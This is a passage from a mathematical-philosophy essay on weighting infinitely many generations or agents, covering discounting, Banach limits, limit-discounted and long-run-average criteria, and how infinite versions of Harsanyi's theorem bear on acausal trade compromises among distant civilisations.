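To write $W$ as a weighted sum of the $U_t$, we match the coefficients of $v_1, v_2, v_3, \dots$ in order. The first generation must have weight 1, and each generation $t \ge 2$ must have weight $\beta^{t-2}(\beta - 0.9)$. As shares of their total, the weights are as follows:

| Society's factor $\beta$ | First generation | Second generation |
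|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 0.099% |

A society that discounts at the same rate as its members therefore makes the first generation a dictator, and later generations count only because the first cares about them. If society discounts more heavily, say with $\beta = 0.8$, the second generation's weight is negative and society violates Pareto preference. Suppose a policy costs the first generation 0.85 units of enjoyment and gives the second one unit. The first generation gains $0.9 - 0.85 = 0.05$, because it cares about the second. The second gains 1 and later generations are unaffected, but society rejects the policy because $0.8 - 0.85$ is negative. *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) shows in a related setting that, at some discount rates, a planner can respect unanimity across generations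 without ignoring any individual.

The table also shows that the weights never become fully equal. As $\beta$ approaches 1, they become more equal, but each generation's share of the total shrinks to zero.

One way to discount and still claim to treat everyone equally is to weight future generations by the probability that humanity survives to their time. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) do this in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, giving each person the same weight if that person exists. If the population is constant and each generation faces a one-in-a-thousand risk of being the last, generation $t$ exists with probability $0.999^{t-1}$. The expected number of generations is then 1,000, and total utility has a finite expectation as long as each person's utility is bounded. The method works whenever the expected number of people who ever live is finite, so the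 risk of extinction has to outweigh population growth. It avoids the conflict between equality and ordinary weights because the expected population is finite, so it does not apply to a population that is certain to be infinite.

### Giving the distant future a vote

Graciela Chichilnisky's objection to discounting is that it makes the present a dictator. Suppose society prefers $x$ to $y$ under discounting, and all utilities lie between 0 and 1. The generations after some date then have so little combined weight that no change in their fortunes could reverse the preference. A Banach limit makes the opposite mistake, since nothing that happens to the first million generations can ever matter. Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, restates two axioms from 1996 that forbid both kinds of dictatorship and characterises the criteria that satisfy them. They combine a discounted sum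 with a purely finitely additive term $\varphi$,

$$W(g) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \lambda_t g_t + \varphi(g),$$

where the $\lambda_t$ are positive and have a finite total. In terms of the Yosida–Hewitt split, both parts of the weights must be non-zero. The half-geometric, half-Banach-limit rule discussed earlier is an example.

The criterion does not treat generations equally, since the $\lambda_t$ still have to shrink. On all bounded profiles, the second term is also one of Lauwers's non-constructible objects. A more practical difficulty arises when society can choose the date of a sacrifice. Suppose generation $N$ can give up two units to provide every later generation with one unit, and the sacrifice can happen only once. Under the half-geometric, half-Banach-limit rule, the generation's loss counts for $2/2^{N+1}$, the later gains count for $1/2^{N+1}$ in the sum, and the Banach limit adds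 ½. The value of the plan is

$$\tfrac12 - \frac{1}{2^{N+1}},$$

which increases with $N$. It is always better to leave the sacrifice to the next generation, but if every generation does so, the value is 0. Pivato found the same kind of endless deferral for hyperreal totals, and here it occurs even though every utility is bounded.

### Letting the discount rate vanish

A different way to treat generations equally is to discount and then let the discount factor $\delta$ approach 1. The outcome depends on whether we keep the total weight fixed. If we do, each generation's weight shrinks to zero and we get an average. If we instead leave the first generation's weight at 1, every other generation's weight approaches 1 too. Jonsson and Voorneveld develop the second idea under the name limit-discounted utilitarianism. Society finds $x$ at least as good as $y$ if

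$$\liminf_{\delta\to1^-}\; \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \delta^{t-1}g_t \;\ge\; 0,$$

where $g$ is the profile of gains from choosing $x$ over $y$. A unit for any one generation is worth 1 in the limit, so Strong Pareto holds and finite swaps make no difference.

This criterion settles cases that defeat the catching-up rule. We saw that none of the explicit rules in the previous section could rank the policy $D$, with gains 1, −2, 2, −2, 2, …, against doing nothing. Its discounted sum is

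$$1 - 2\delta + 2\delta^2 - \dots = 1 - \frac{2\delta}{1+\delta} = \frac{1-\delta}{1+\delta},$$

which approaches 0, so society is indifferent. The policy $D^+$, which adds half a unit for the first generation, is then worth ½ and beats doing nothing. Society no longer has a reason to exchange $D^+$ for $D$ in two steps.

The order of generations still matters. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … ranks above 0, 1, 0, 1, … because their discounted difference is $1/(1+\delta)$, which approaches ½ as $\delta$ approaches 1. Jonsson and Voorneveld defend this ranking with the principle that delaying a stream by one generation makes it neither better nor worse if the new first generation receives the stream's long-run average. The average of 1, 0, 1, 0, … is ½, so ½, 1, 0, 1, 0, … is equally good, and 0, 1, 0, 1, … is worse because it starts with 0 instead of ½.

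To see why the average is the right amount, suppose that putting $c$ in front of 1, 0, 1, 0, … leaves society indifferent, and that adding the same first generation to two streams never changes their ranking. Then putting $c$ in front twice also leaves society indifferent. The stream $c, c, 1, 0, 1, 0, \dots$ differs from the original only in its first two places, where the total is $2c$ instead of 1, so $c$ must be ½, the stream's average. The postponement principle, Strong Pareto and the condition that adding the same stream to both options doesn't change their ranking together determine the criterion for all pairs whose gains have a convergent sum or eventually repeat.

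Society's ranking is still incomplete. Jonsson and Voorneveld describe a change whose running total is 0 from generation $k!$ up to $2\cdot k!$, for every $k$, and 1 otherwise. Its discounted value keeps swinging between ¾ and 1 as the discount factor approaches 1, so society cannot rank the change against a gift of 0.9 units to the first generation alone. An explicit rule must leave some such gaps, because Zame's theorem shows that no complete ranking with the same properties can be explicitly described.

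### Long-run averages

Keeping the total weight fixed instead leads to the long-run average whenever one exists. Nakamura gives axioms that single out this average. Society must approve of any common improvement, be indifferent to finite swaps, and not react abruptly to small changes in everyone's utility. Adding the same amount to one generation's utility under both options must leave their ranking unchanged. The remaining axiom, mean consistency, lets society judge an infinite stream by its beginnings. Suppose that in both streams $x$ and $y$, every generation's utility after date $T$ is replaced with the average of the first $T$ utilities. If society finds the modified $x$ at least as good as the modified $y$ for all sufficiently late $T$, it must rank the original streams the same way. On streams that have a long-run average, these axioms hold exactly when society ranks by that average.

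Approving of common improvements is much weaker than Strict Pareto. It has to be weaker because, in the holidaymakers' city, each person $i$ gets a benefit of $1/i$, and the long-run average of these benefits is zero.

For streams without a long-run average, Nakamura strengthens the condition on adding the same amounts so that it covers whole streams. Society must then use a linear rule whose value lies between the lower and upper limits of the running averages. These rules are Banach limits, but they differ from one another less than Banach limits in general do. They all give the winning blocks a value between ⅓ and ⅔, and the stream with ever longer runs of zeros and ones its average of ½. A second set of axioms, which uses the average only after every $k$th generation, gives bounds that Nakamura describes as more stringent. For bounded utilities the two sets of bounds coincide, because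 the change in the running average over any $k$ generations tends to zero.

Nakamura uses the axiom of choice to prove that these linear rules exist, and leaves open whether the axiom is necessary. Lauwers's theorem implies that dependent choice is not enough, because each rule gives every generation zero weight and the whole population a weight of 1.

Society could have an explicit and complete ranking if it gave up linearity, for example by using the lower limit of the running averages. Nakamura shows that a closely related rule satisfies the original axioms on all bounded streams. But such a society violates Harsanyi's assumptions about risk. Suppose one policy gives one unit of utility to each generation in the winning blocks, and another gives one unit to each of the other generations. The running averages for each policy have a lower limit of ⅓. A fair coin toss between the policies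 gives every generation an expected utility of ½, so a society that applies the rule to expected utilities strictly prefers the coin toss to both policies. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either.

### A very large finite population

Khan and Stinchcombe (2023), in *Intergenerational equity and sustainability*, argue that we should treat an infinite population as an approximation to a very large finite one. They consider generations 0 to $T$, give each the same weight, and let $T$ grow. Non-standard analysis then lets them work with a single population in which $T$ is an infinite whole number. Each generation has infinitesimal weight, and society can be indifferent to practically every reordering, including one that exchanges the earliest generations with the latest.

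Their model shows that a Banach limit can look perfectly patient, because it is shift-invariant, and still neglect most of the future. Suppose society discounts with the factor $\delta = 1 - 1/n$ over a horizon of $T = n^2$ generations, and let $n$ grow. Neighbouring generations have almost the same weight, so the rule is shift-invariant in the limit. But the second half of the horizon has about $e^{-n/2}$ of the total weight, which shrinks to zero. In the limit, a benefit to the first half of all generations is therefore worth 1 and the same benefit to the second half is worth 0, whereas each would be worth ½ with equal weights.

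The model can also be used to defend zero weights. Khan and Stinchcombe say that the usual examples in which patient societies violate Pareto conditions improve the lives of only a negligible part of the population. The holidaymakers' city fits this description in a sense, because for any fixed positive amount, only finitely many people gain more than that amount. How convincing this defence is depends on whether the population is a stand-in for a large finite one. In a finite population of $T$ people, the city's average benefit is small but positive, so society would choose the city over the mountains.

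Khan and Stinchcombe use the model to study irreversible environmental harm. A society with the preferences they model accepts only sustainable policies in such cases, whereas one that discounts may accept the damage. They also allow society to be averse to inequality between generations by applying a concave function to each generation's utility before averaging.

The choice of $T$ is still arbitrary. For the winning blocks, the average is infinitely close to ⅔ if the infinite number $T$ has the form $2\cdot4^K$, and infinitely close to ⅓ if it has the form $4^K$.

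## A compromise among infinitely many acausal trading partners

The literature on acausal trade also replaces an infinite population with a finite one. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) starts from a game by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter and must choose, without communicating, between giving two dollars to each of the other players and taking five dollars. Each player does better by taking the five dollars, whatever the others do. But if the players think so similarly that they will all make the same choice, each gets 38 dollars if they give and only five if they take, so each has a reason to give. Oesterheld thinks that distant civilisations are in a similar position, and that those that reason alike should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions.

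This model has finitely many players. Oesterheld requires the compromise to satisfy Pareto preference and gets the weights from the finite version of Harsanyi's theorem. He grants that the universe may well be infinite and that this causes severe complications, but expects most of his conclusions to survive. Treutlein also assumes finitely many agents and calls this a problem, because the most likely universe large enough for such cooperation is infinite. He worries more about a continuum of agents with a continuum of value systems. It may be possible to approximate them with a finite list, but he thinks the general case could bring "qualitatively new problems".

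We found no work that applies an infinite version of Harsanyi's theorem to acausal trade, so the application below is our own reasoning. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this literature says such cooperation is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

A compromise is well defined only if weights exist, they are determinate enough to settle the choices the agents face, and each agent can work out the same weights alone, since the agents cannot talk to each other.

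### Giving one unit and receiving two

Weights are useless if the agents' own utilities aren't meaningful. Suppose infinitely many people play Hofstadter's game. Everyone receives infinitely many dollars whether every second player gives or all of them do, so the additional cooperation doesn't increase anyone's total.

Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, calls the general problem infinitarian paralysis. If a world already contains infinite good and infinite bad, no finite change affects either total, so it seems not to matter what anyone does. Acausal cooperation differs in that an agent's choice is evidence about what infinitely many similar agents choose. Oesterheld leaves open whether this makes the problem easier or harder. The correlation doesn't help in the infinite version of Hofstadter's game, because the totals stay the same even when half of all players change their minds.

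Another of Oesterheld's calculations looks safer. Each of $n$ agents produces $b$ units of utility for each of $k$ others, chosen at random. Any given agent has a chance of $k/n$ of being among those whom another agent helps, so it expects to receive

$$n\cdot\frac{k}{n}\cdot b = kb.$$

Although $n$ cancels, the result may not carry over to infinitely many agents, because nobody can pick an agent at random from an infinite list with equal chances unless we allow de Finetti's lottery. Without it, the agents need another rule for choosing whom to help, and some of these rules would seem to give the agents implausibly large gains.

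Suppose each agent has one unit of effort, which it can devote to anyone's goals. Agents 1 and 2 work for agent 1, agents 3 and 4 work for agent 2, agents 5 and 6 work for agent 3, and so on. Everyone gives one unit and receives two. If three agents work for each agent instead, everyone receives three. This is impossible in a finite group, because the units received must add up to the units given. In the infinite group, we can improve every such arrangement for everyone, so none of them is Pareto optimal. Choosing different weights does not help, because three units for everyone are worth more than two under any weights.

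The trick depends on agents' helping particular individuals. Real agents could not do this, since they have no idea who the individuals are. At best they can guess which value systems are common and promote those. Treutlein's model has this feature. Each agent has a type, which consists of its values and its situation, and beliefs and utilities depend only on types. If agents of type $t'$ follow the strategy $\alpha_{t'}$, an agent of type $t$ has the expected utility

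$$u_{t,t}(\alpha_t) + (n-1)\sum_{t'} p(t'\mid t)\,u_{t',t}(\alpha_{t'}).$$

The first term is what the agent contributes to its own goals. In the second, $p(t'\mid t)$ is the probability it assigns to a given other agent having type $t'$, and $u_{t',t}$ is what an agent of type $t'$ contributes to the goals of type $t$. Treutlein points out that the first term hardly matters for large $n$.

If we divide by $n-1$ and let $n$ grow, the first term disappears and the sum becomes the average contribution per agent, which is finite as long as the individual contributions are bounded. In Hofstadter's game, this average equals two dollars times the share of players who give, so it is again better if everyone gives than if half do. The trick also stops working, because the shares of effort that go to different types cannot add up to more than 1. If a third of all agents work for one type, that type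 receives a third of a unit per agent.

This repair changes what some agents care about. Bostrom points out that someone who wants as much good as possible prefers a large world to a small one with the same value density (the average amount of value per region). That matters less here, because the agents cannot change the size of an infinite universe. Other values do not fit into the model at all. An agent might want at least one proof of a certain theorem to exist somewhere and see no value in further copies. In an infinite universe somebody has probably found the proof already, in which case this agent has nothing to trade for.

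### Zero weight for each agent, positive weight for each type

If there are finitely many types, we can easily pass the first test by treating each type as one person and applying the finite theorem.

The theorem does not determine the weights. If the agents count everyone equally, on scales that they accept as comparable, the weight of a type is its share of the population, and each individual agent has weight zero. We saw earlier that a society with such weights has no reason to save one person's life when nobody else is affected. Acausal traders compare policies that all agents of a type follow, so every policy affects infinitely many agents, and the zero weights are not a problem by themselves. The compromise would still give no guidance to an agent whose choice has no counterpart elsewhere, but that agent would also have nobody to cooperate with in that choice.

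The problem arises in the second test, because a type's share can depend on the order in which we count the agents. Suppose each agent of type A gains one unit from a policy and each agent of type B loses 0.6 units. If $s$ is A's share, the policy is worth $s - 0.6(1-s)$, so it passes only if A's share is above 0.375. As with the even-numbered people earlier, A's share may be ½ in one order, so the policy passes, and ⅓ in another, so it fails.

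We might hope to avoid counting the agents by letting them bargain. Treutlein prefers bargaining for a different reason, which is that weights chosen by a formula can leave a partner worse off than no deal would. One such formula rescales all utility functions to the same variance and adds them. In Treutlein's example, two players each choose between two actions.

| Action | Effect on player 1 | Effect on player 2 |
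|---|---|---|
| Player 1 acts selfishly | 0 | −3 |
| Player 1 helps | −1 | 0 |
| Player 2 acts selfishly | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 helps | −3 | 2 |

Without a deal, both players act selfishly and each get 0. The variances of their utilities are equal, so the formula maximises the sum. Player 1 should then help and player 2 should not, which leaves player 1 with −1 and player 2 with 3, so player 1 has no reason to accept the deal.

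Treutlein's favourite alternative is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over the outcome without a deal. A product of infinitely many gains usually makes no sense, but we can take the $n$th root for a group of $n$ agents before letting $n$ grow. If type $t$ has share $q_t$ and each of its members gains $g_t$, the agents then maximise

$$\prod_t g_t^{\,q_t}.$$

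The shares appear again, this time as exponents in the product. If types A and B divide one unit of utility, the product is largest when A's gain equals A's share. A's goals therefore receive either half or a third of a unit, depending again on how we count.

This dependence on numbers is intentional. Treutlein considers three players, two of whom have the same utility function. The Nash solution gives two thirds of the surplus to the goal these two share. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it half, which Treutlein considers a drawback because it ignores that two players share the goal. Anyone who agrees with him needs to know the number of agents of each type, or at least their proportions.

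### What could fix the shares

Agents have positions in space, so we don't have to list them in an arbitrary order. Bostrom defines value density for a world that is roughly uniform on a large scale. We draw a sphere around some point, divide the net value inside it by the sphere's volume, and let the sphere grow. If the ratio approaches the same number wherever we put the centre, that number is the density. We can define each type's share in the same way, using the fraction of agents inside the sphere that are of that type.

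Bostrom's two main objections to this method are that it gives no answer for worlds that are not uniform enough, and that it makes the arrangement of people morally important, since moving people around could change the density without making anyone better or worse off.

The shape of the region can matter too. Suppose an infinite plane divides space, with type A agents on one side and type B agents on the other, at equal density. A's share tends to ½ if we count agents within growing spheres, wherever we centre them, but it is ⅔ if we count within growing boxes that always reach twice as far on A's side as on B's. In models of eternal inflation, where space keeps producing new regions, the proportions likewise depend on where one cuts off the count. Cosmologists call this the measure problem.

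If the types are instead scattered at random, with the same chances everywhere, the law of large numbers implies that each type's share approaches the same value in any growing region of a reasonable shape. Spatial frequencies therefore pass the second test in a statistically uniform universe, but may fail it in others.

I think acausal traders can say more than this, because they can treat the shares as uncertain. Treutlein's model assumes that the probabilities of the players' types do not change if we swap the players. Suppose this is true of an infinite sequence of players. De Finetti's theorem then implies that the agent's beliefs are the same as if nature had first drawn the chances of the types and then drawn each player's type independently with those chances. For any order that we fix without looking at the types, the long-run shares equal these unknown chances with probability 1.

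Some ways of ordering the agents still give different shares. But to construct one, we would have to know which agents have which type, for example to put two of type B after each one of type A. An agent who knows nothing about its individual partners cannot do this. It can treat the share of type A like the bias of a coin tossed forever. The argument does not cover an agent who expects nearby civilisations to resemble its own more than distant ones do. That agent's beliefs change when we swap players, so it has to go back to counting by region.

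### Infinitely many types

With infinitely many types, the shares of the individual types may still add up to 1, as when the $n$th most common type has share $1/2^n$. The weights are then countably additive, and little changes. But every type may instead have share zero, for example because no two agents have exactly the same values.

If all shares are zero, the compromise may be indifferent to a trade from which everybody gains, just as the holidaymakers' society is indifferent between the city and the mountains. Oesterheld requires only Pareto preference, which permits this. Such indifference is odd for citizens and worse for traders, since they joined only for such gains.

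The Nash solution fails in this case. Suppose the types have one unit of utility to divide. Their gains must have a finite total, so for any positive amount, all but finitely many types gain less than that. Maximising the product of gains is the same as maximising the average of their logarithms, and that average is $-\infty$ for every division, so all divisions are tied, including very lopsided ones.

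The weights may not exist either. The earlier construction of finitely additive weights needed bounded utilities and a common improvement. Treutlein assumes that some deal makes every player better off. With finitely many types, such a deal is a common improvement, because every player gains at least as much as the one who gains least. With infinitely many types, it may not be. A compromise that satisfies Pareto preference may then have no non-negative weights.

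We can get countably additive weights, regardless of the frequencies, by basing them on the length of an agent's description. We choose a language in which descriptions are strings of zeros and ones and no description is the beginning of another. A type whose shortest description has $\ell$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$. These weights add up to at most 1. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and write down the results as bits, the chance that the sequence starts with a given description of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. The sequence can start with at most one of the shortest descriptions, so these chances add up to at most 1. Every type that has a description gets a positive weight, so if the compromise maximises the weighted sum, it never leaves out a gain for one of these types that makes no other type worse off.

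Under these weights, a type that takes 20 more bits to describe counts for about a millionth as much, which agents with complicated values would hardly consider impartial. The weights are easier to defend as a guess about how common each type is, on the assumption that simpler values are more common, but then evidence about the actual frequencies should replace them.

The weights also depend on the language used to describe the types. Suppose types A and B each take ten bits to describe, so they have equal weights. If they are the only types affected, the policy under which A gains one unit and B loses 0.6 passes. In a second language, A takes eleven bits and B still takes ten. A then has half of B's weight, and the same policy fails.

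A standard result limits such differences. If a program of $c$ bits translates descriptions from one general-purpose language into another, then no type's shortest description grows by more than about $c$ bits, so no weight falls by more than a factor of about $2^c$. This is useful in theories about the long run, where a constant factor eventually stops mattering, but it doesn't help when the adoption of a policy depends on whether a share is ½ or ⅓. Also, no program can compute the length of the shortest description in a general-purpose language in every case.

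Spatial frequencies, when they exist, at least depend on what the universe contains. Description lengths always give us weights, but we have to choose the language, and the agents' preferences don't determine that choice.

### Arriving at the same weights

If the agents choose different weights, some gains from trade remain unused by Treutlein's theorem, at least if each agent's set of achievable results has a smooth boundary. Treutlein does not say how large the loss is in general, but it is easy to calculate in a simple case.

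Take one agent of type A and one of type B. Each has one unit of resources to divide between the two types' goals, and an amount $a$ spent on a goal produces $\sqrt{a}$ units of utility. Suppose each agent gives its own goal $r$ times as much weight as the other's. It then maximises $r\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{1-a}$, where $a$ is what it spends on its own goal. The best choice produces $r/\sqrt{r^2+1}$ for its own goal and $1/\sqrt{r^2+1}$ for the other's. Since both agents do this, each type ends up with

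$$\frac{r+1}{\sqrt{r^2+1}}.$$

| Weight on own goal relative to the other's | Utility of each type |
|---|---|
| 1 (same weights) | 1.414 |
| 1.1 | 1.413 |
| 2 | 1.342 |
| 10 | 1.095 |
| 1,024 | 1.001 |
| No cooperation | 1 |

Cooperation is worth up to 0.414 to each type. If both agents favour themselves by 10%, they lose less than 1% of this gain. If they favour themselves two to one, they lose about 18% of it, and at 1,024 to one they lose almost all of it. So the third test is a matter of degree, at least when agents can divide their effort as finely as they like. If they must accept or reject a single policy, a small disagreement can reverse the decision.

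Description-length weights do badly here because each civilisation would naturally use a language in which its own values are easy to express. If each agent's own type takes ten fewer bits to describe than the other's, the row for 1,024 applies. Ten bits is a very small difference between two languages that developed on different planets.

Discounting by distance leads to the same result. Suppose agents are evenly spaced along a line and each halves a partner's weight with every step. Two agents ten steps apart then each give themselves 1,024 times the weight they give the other. Bostrom rejects spatial discounting on moral grounds and quotes Derek Parfit, who thought nobody would defend caring some percentage less about people for each yard of distance. Another problem with spatial discounting for traders is that everyone discounts from a different place.

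Type shares are more promising, since they do not depend on which agent does the counting. But agents with different evidence may estimate them differently, and agents of different types always have different evidence, because each knows its own type. Suppose all agents initially think that A's share is equally likely to be ½ or ⅓. An agent who learns that it is type A should take this as evidence for the larger share, and an agent who learns that it is type B should take this as evidence for the smaller one. Now suppose a policy gives A one unit and leaves B 0.7 units worse off. It passes if A's expected share is above 0.412.

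| Who estimates | Expected share of A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, before learning their own type | 0.417 | Pass |
| An agent of type A | 0.433 | Pass |
| An agent of type B | 0.405 | Fail |

Treutlein's agents take their own type into account, as in the last two rows. Oesterheld recommends that agents choose the compromise from the point of view in the first row and stick to it. In his example, two agents will each control a machine that makes one flavour of cake, but they don't yet know which flavour. They would naturally agree on equal weights. Once they learn the flavour, the agent who likes it less would prefer other weights, but both expected to benefit from the agreement when they made it. In our example, everyone accepts the policy under this approach. The approach only works if the agents started with the same probabilities. Treutlein also assumes this and would like future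 work to relax the assumption.

Even agents with the same information may have to choose between several equally good rules. Treutlein suggests they look for a Schelling point, a solution that stands out enough for each to expect the others to choose it. He thinks the Nash solution may be one because it is simple and follows from plausible axioms. He also mentions that literature searches return more than ten times as many papers about it as about the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, though he admits this may be because economists found it first.

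By this standard, the long-run shares of a uniform universe are a good candidate. No particular non-principal ultrafilter would work, because the agents have no formula that singles one out. This doesn't matter if every such ultrafilter ranks the available policies the same way, but if the rankings differ, the agents have no way to agree on which one to use.

Oesterheld gives an example of how badly agents can do when they have to break a tie without communicating. Twenty people receive a letter saying that if exactly five of them reply, those five will get a billion dollars each. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Since they all reason in the same way, the best they can do is each reply with probability ¼, and then exactly five reply only about 20% of the time. If infinitely many agents had to choose between two equally natural ways of counting and each tossed a coin, half would choose one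 way and half the other.

### Ignoring all but finitely many partners

An agent cannot think about infinitely many partners one by one, so it would help to ignore most of them. Nascimento's stability theorem can bound the resulting error. The theorem is about finite groups, but we can take the group to be the partners the agent keeps and society's utility to be the full infinite compromise, $W$. If $W$ never departs from the group's unanimous weak preferences by more than $\epsilon$, some non-negative weighted sum of the group's utilities, plus a constant, is within $\epsilon/2$ of $W$.

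Let partner $i$ have weight $1/2^i$, and let all utilities lie between 0 and 1. The partners after the tenth have a total weight of 1/1,024, so they can make $W$ disagree with the first ten by at most that amount. If we drop them and add a constant equal to their weighted sum when each has a utility of ½, the error is at most half of their total weight, or 1/2,048. If every combination of utilities can occur, no other sum over the first ten has a smaller maximum error. Nascimento proves that when the set of options is compact and the utilities are continuous, the smallest possible error is exactly half of the largest disagreement.

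If the weights are instead purely finitely additive, with total weight 1, then considering any finite number of partners gives no smaller a worst-case error than considering none. Suppose again that every combination of utilities can occur, and take any finite group. Compare two outcomes that are the same for the group, but in which everyone else has utility 0 in one and 1 in the other. The compromise gives these outcomes the values 0 and 1. Any sum over the group gives them the same value, so it must be wrong by at least ½ about one of them. Assigning ½ to every outcome, without considering any partners, is never wrong by more than ½.

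When every combination can occur, the smallest possible error is half the weight outside the group. For the earlier rule that is half geometric and half Banach limit, this error is always more than ¼.

If the agent only has to choose among lotteries over a fixed, finite set of outcomes, it can approximate the full compromise using finitely many partners. Suppose there are ten outcomes. Each partner's utility function is then a list of ten numbers between 0 and 1. We divide the range from 0 to 1 into a hundred equal steps and put two partners in the same class if their numbers fall into the same step for every outcome. This gives finitely many classes. From each class with positive weight, we pick one representative and assign them the weight of the whole class. Nobody's utility differs from their representative's by more than 0.01 for any outcome, so the weighted sum of the representatives'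 utilities is within 0.01 of the full compromise for every lottery. With finer steps, we can make the error as small as we like.

This works for all finitely additive weights, including those that give every individual zero weight. It also confirms Treutlein's guess that one might replace a continuum of value systems with a finite list, as long as the menu is finite. The number of classes can be very large, but by Carathéodory's theorem, eleven of the representatives, suitably weighted, are enough to produce the same ten values.

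In the holidaymakers example, person 1,000's utility is within 1/1,000 of society's for every lottery, but this person prefers the city to the mountains, while society is indifferent. However small the error is, it can decide the choice between options that society values almost equally. The agent may also need new representatives if the available options change.

An agent who uses representatives still takes everyone into account, because it must know how values are distributed over the whole population to choose them. Keeping the first ten partners on a list is easier, but the outcome then depends on whose list is used. If each agent puts itself first and the other agent second, with weights ½ and ¼, the result matches the row of the table where everyone favours themselves two to one. If the other agent comes tenth, the ratio is 512 to one and hardly any cooperation is left. The rounding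 error of 1/2,048 is tiny compared with this effect of the ordering.

A common list would avoid this, but then everyone after the tenth place would have to work for the goals of the first ten and could count on nothing in return. Oesterheld warns that if we find a clever way to exclude others from the compromise, this is evidence that others are excluding us. Treutlein worries about groups of agents who would do better by leaving and cooperating among themselves, and here such a group would contain all but ten of the partners.
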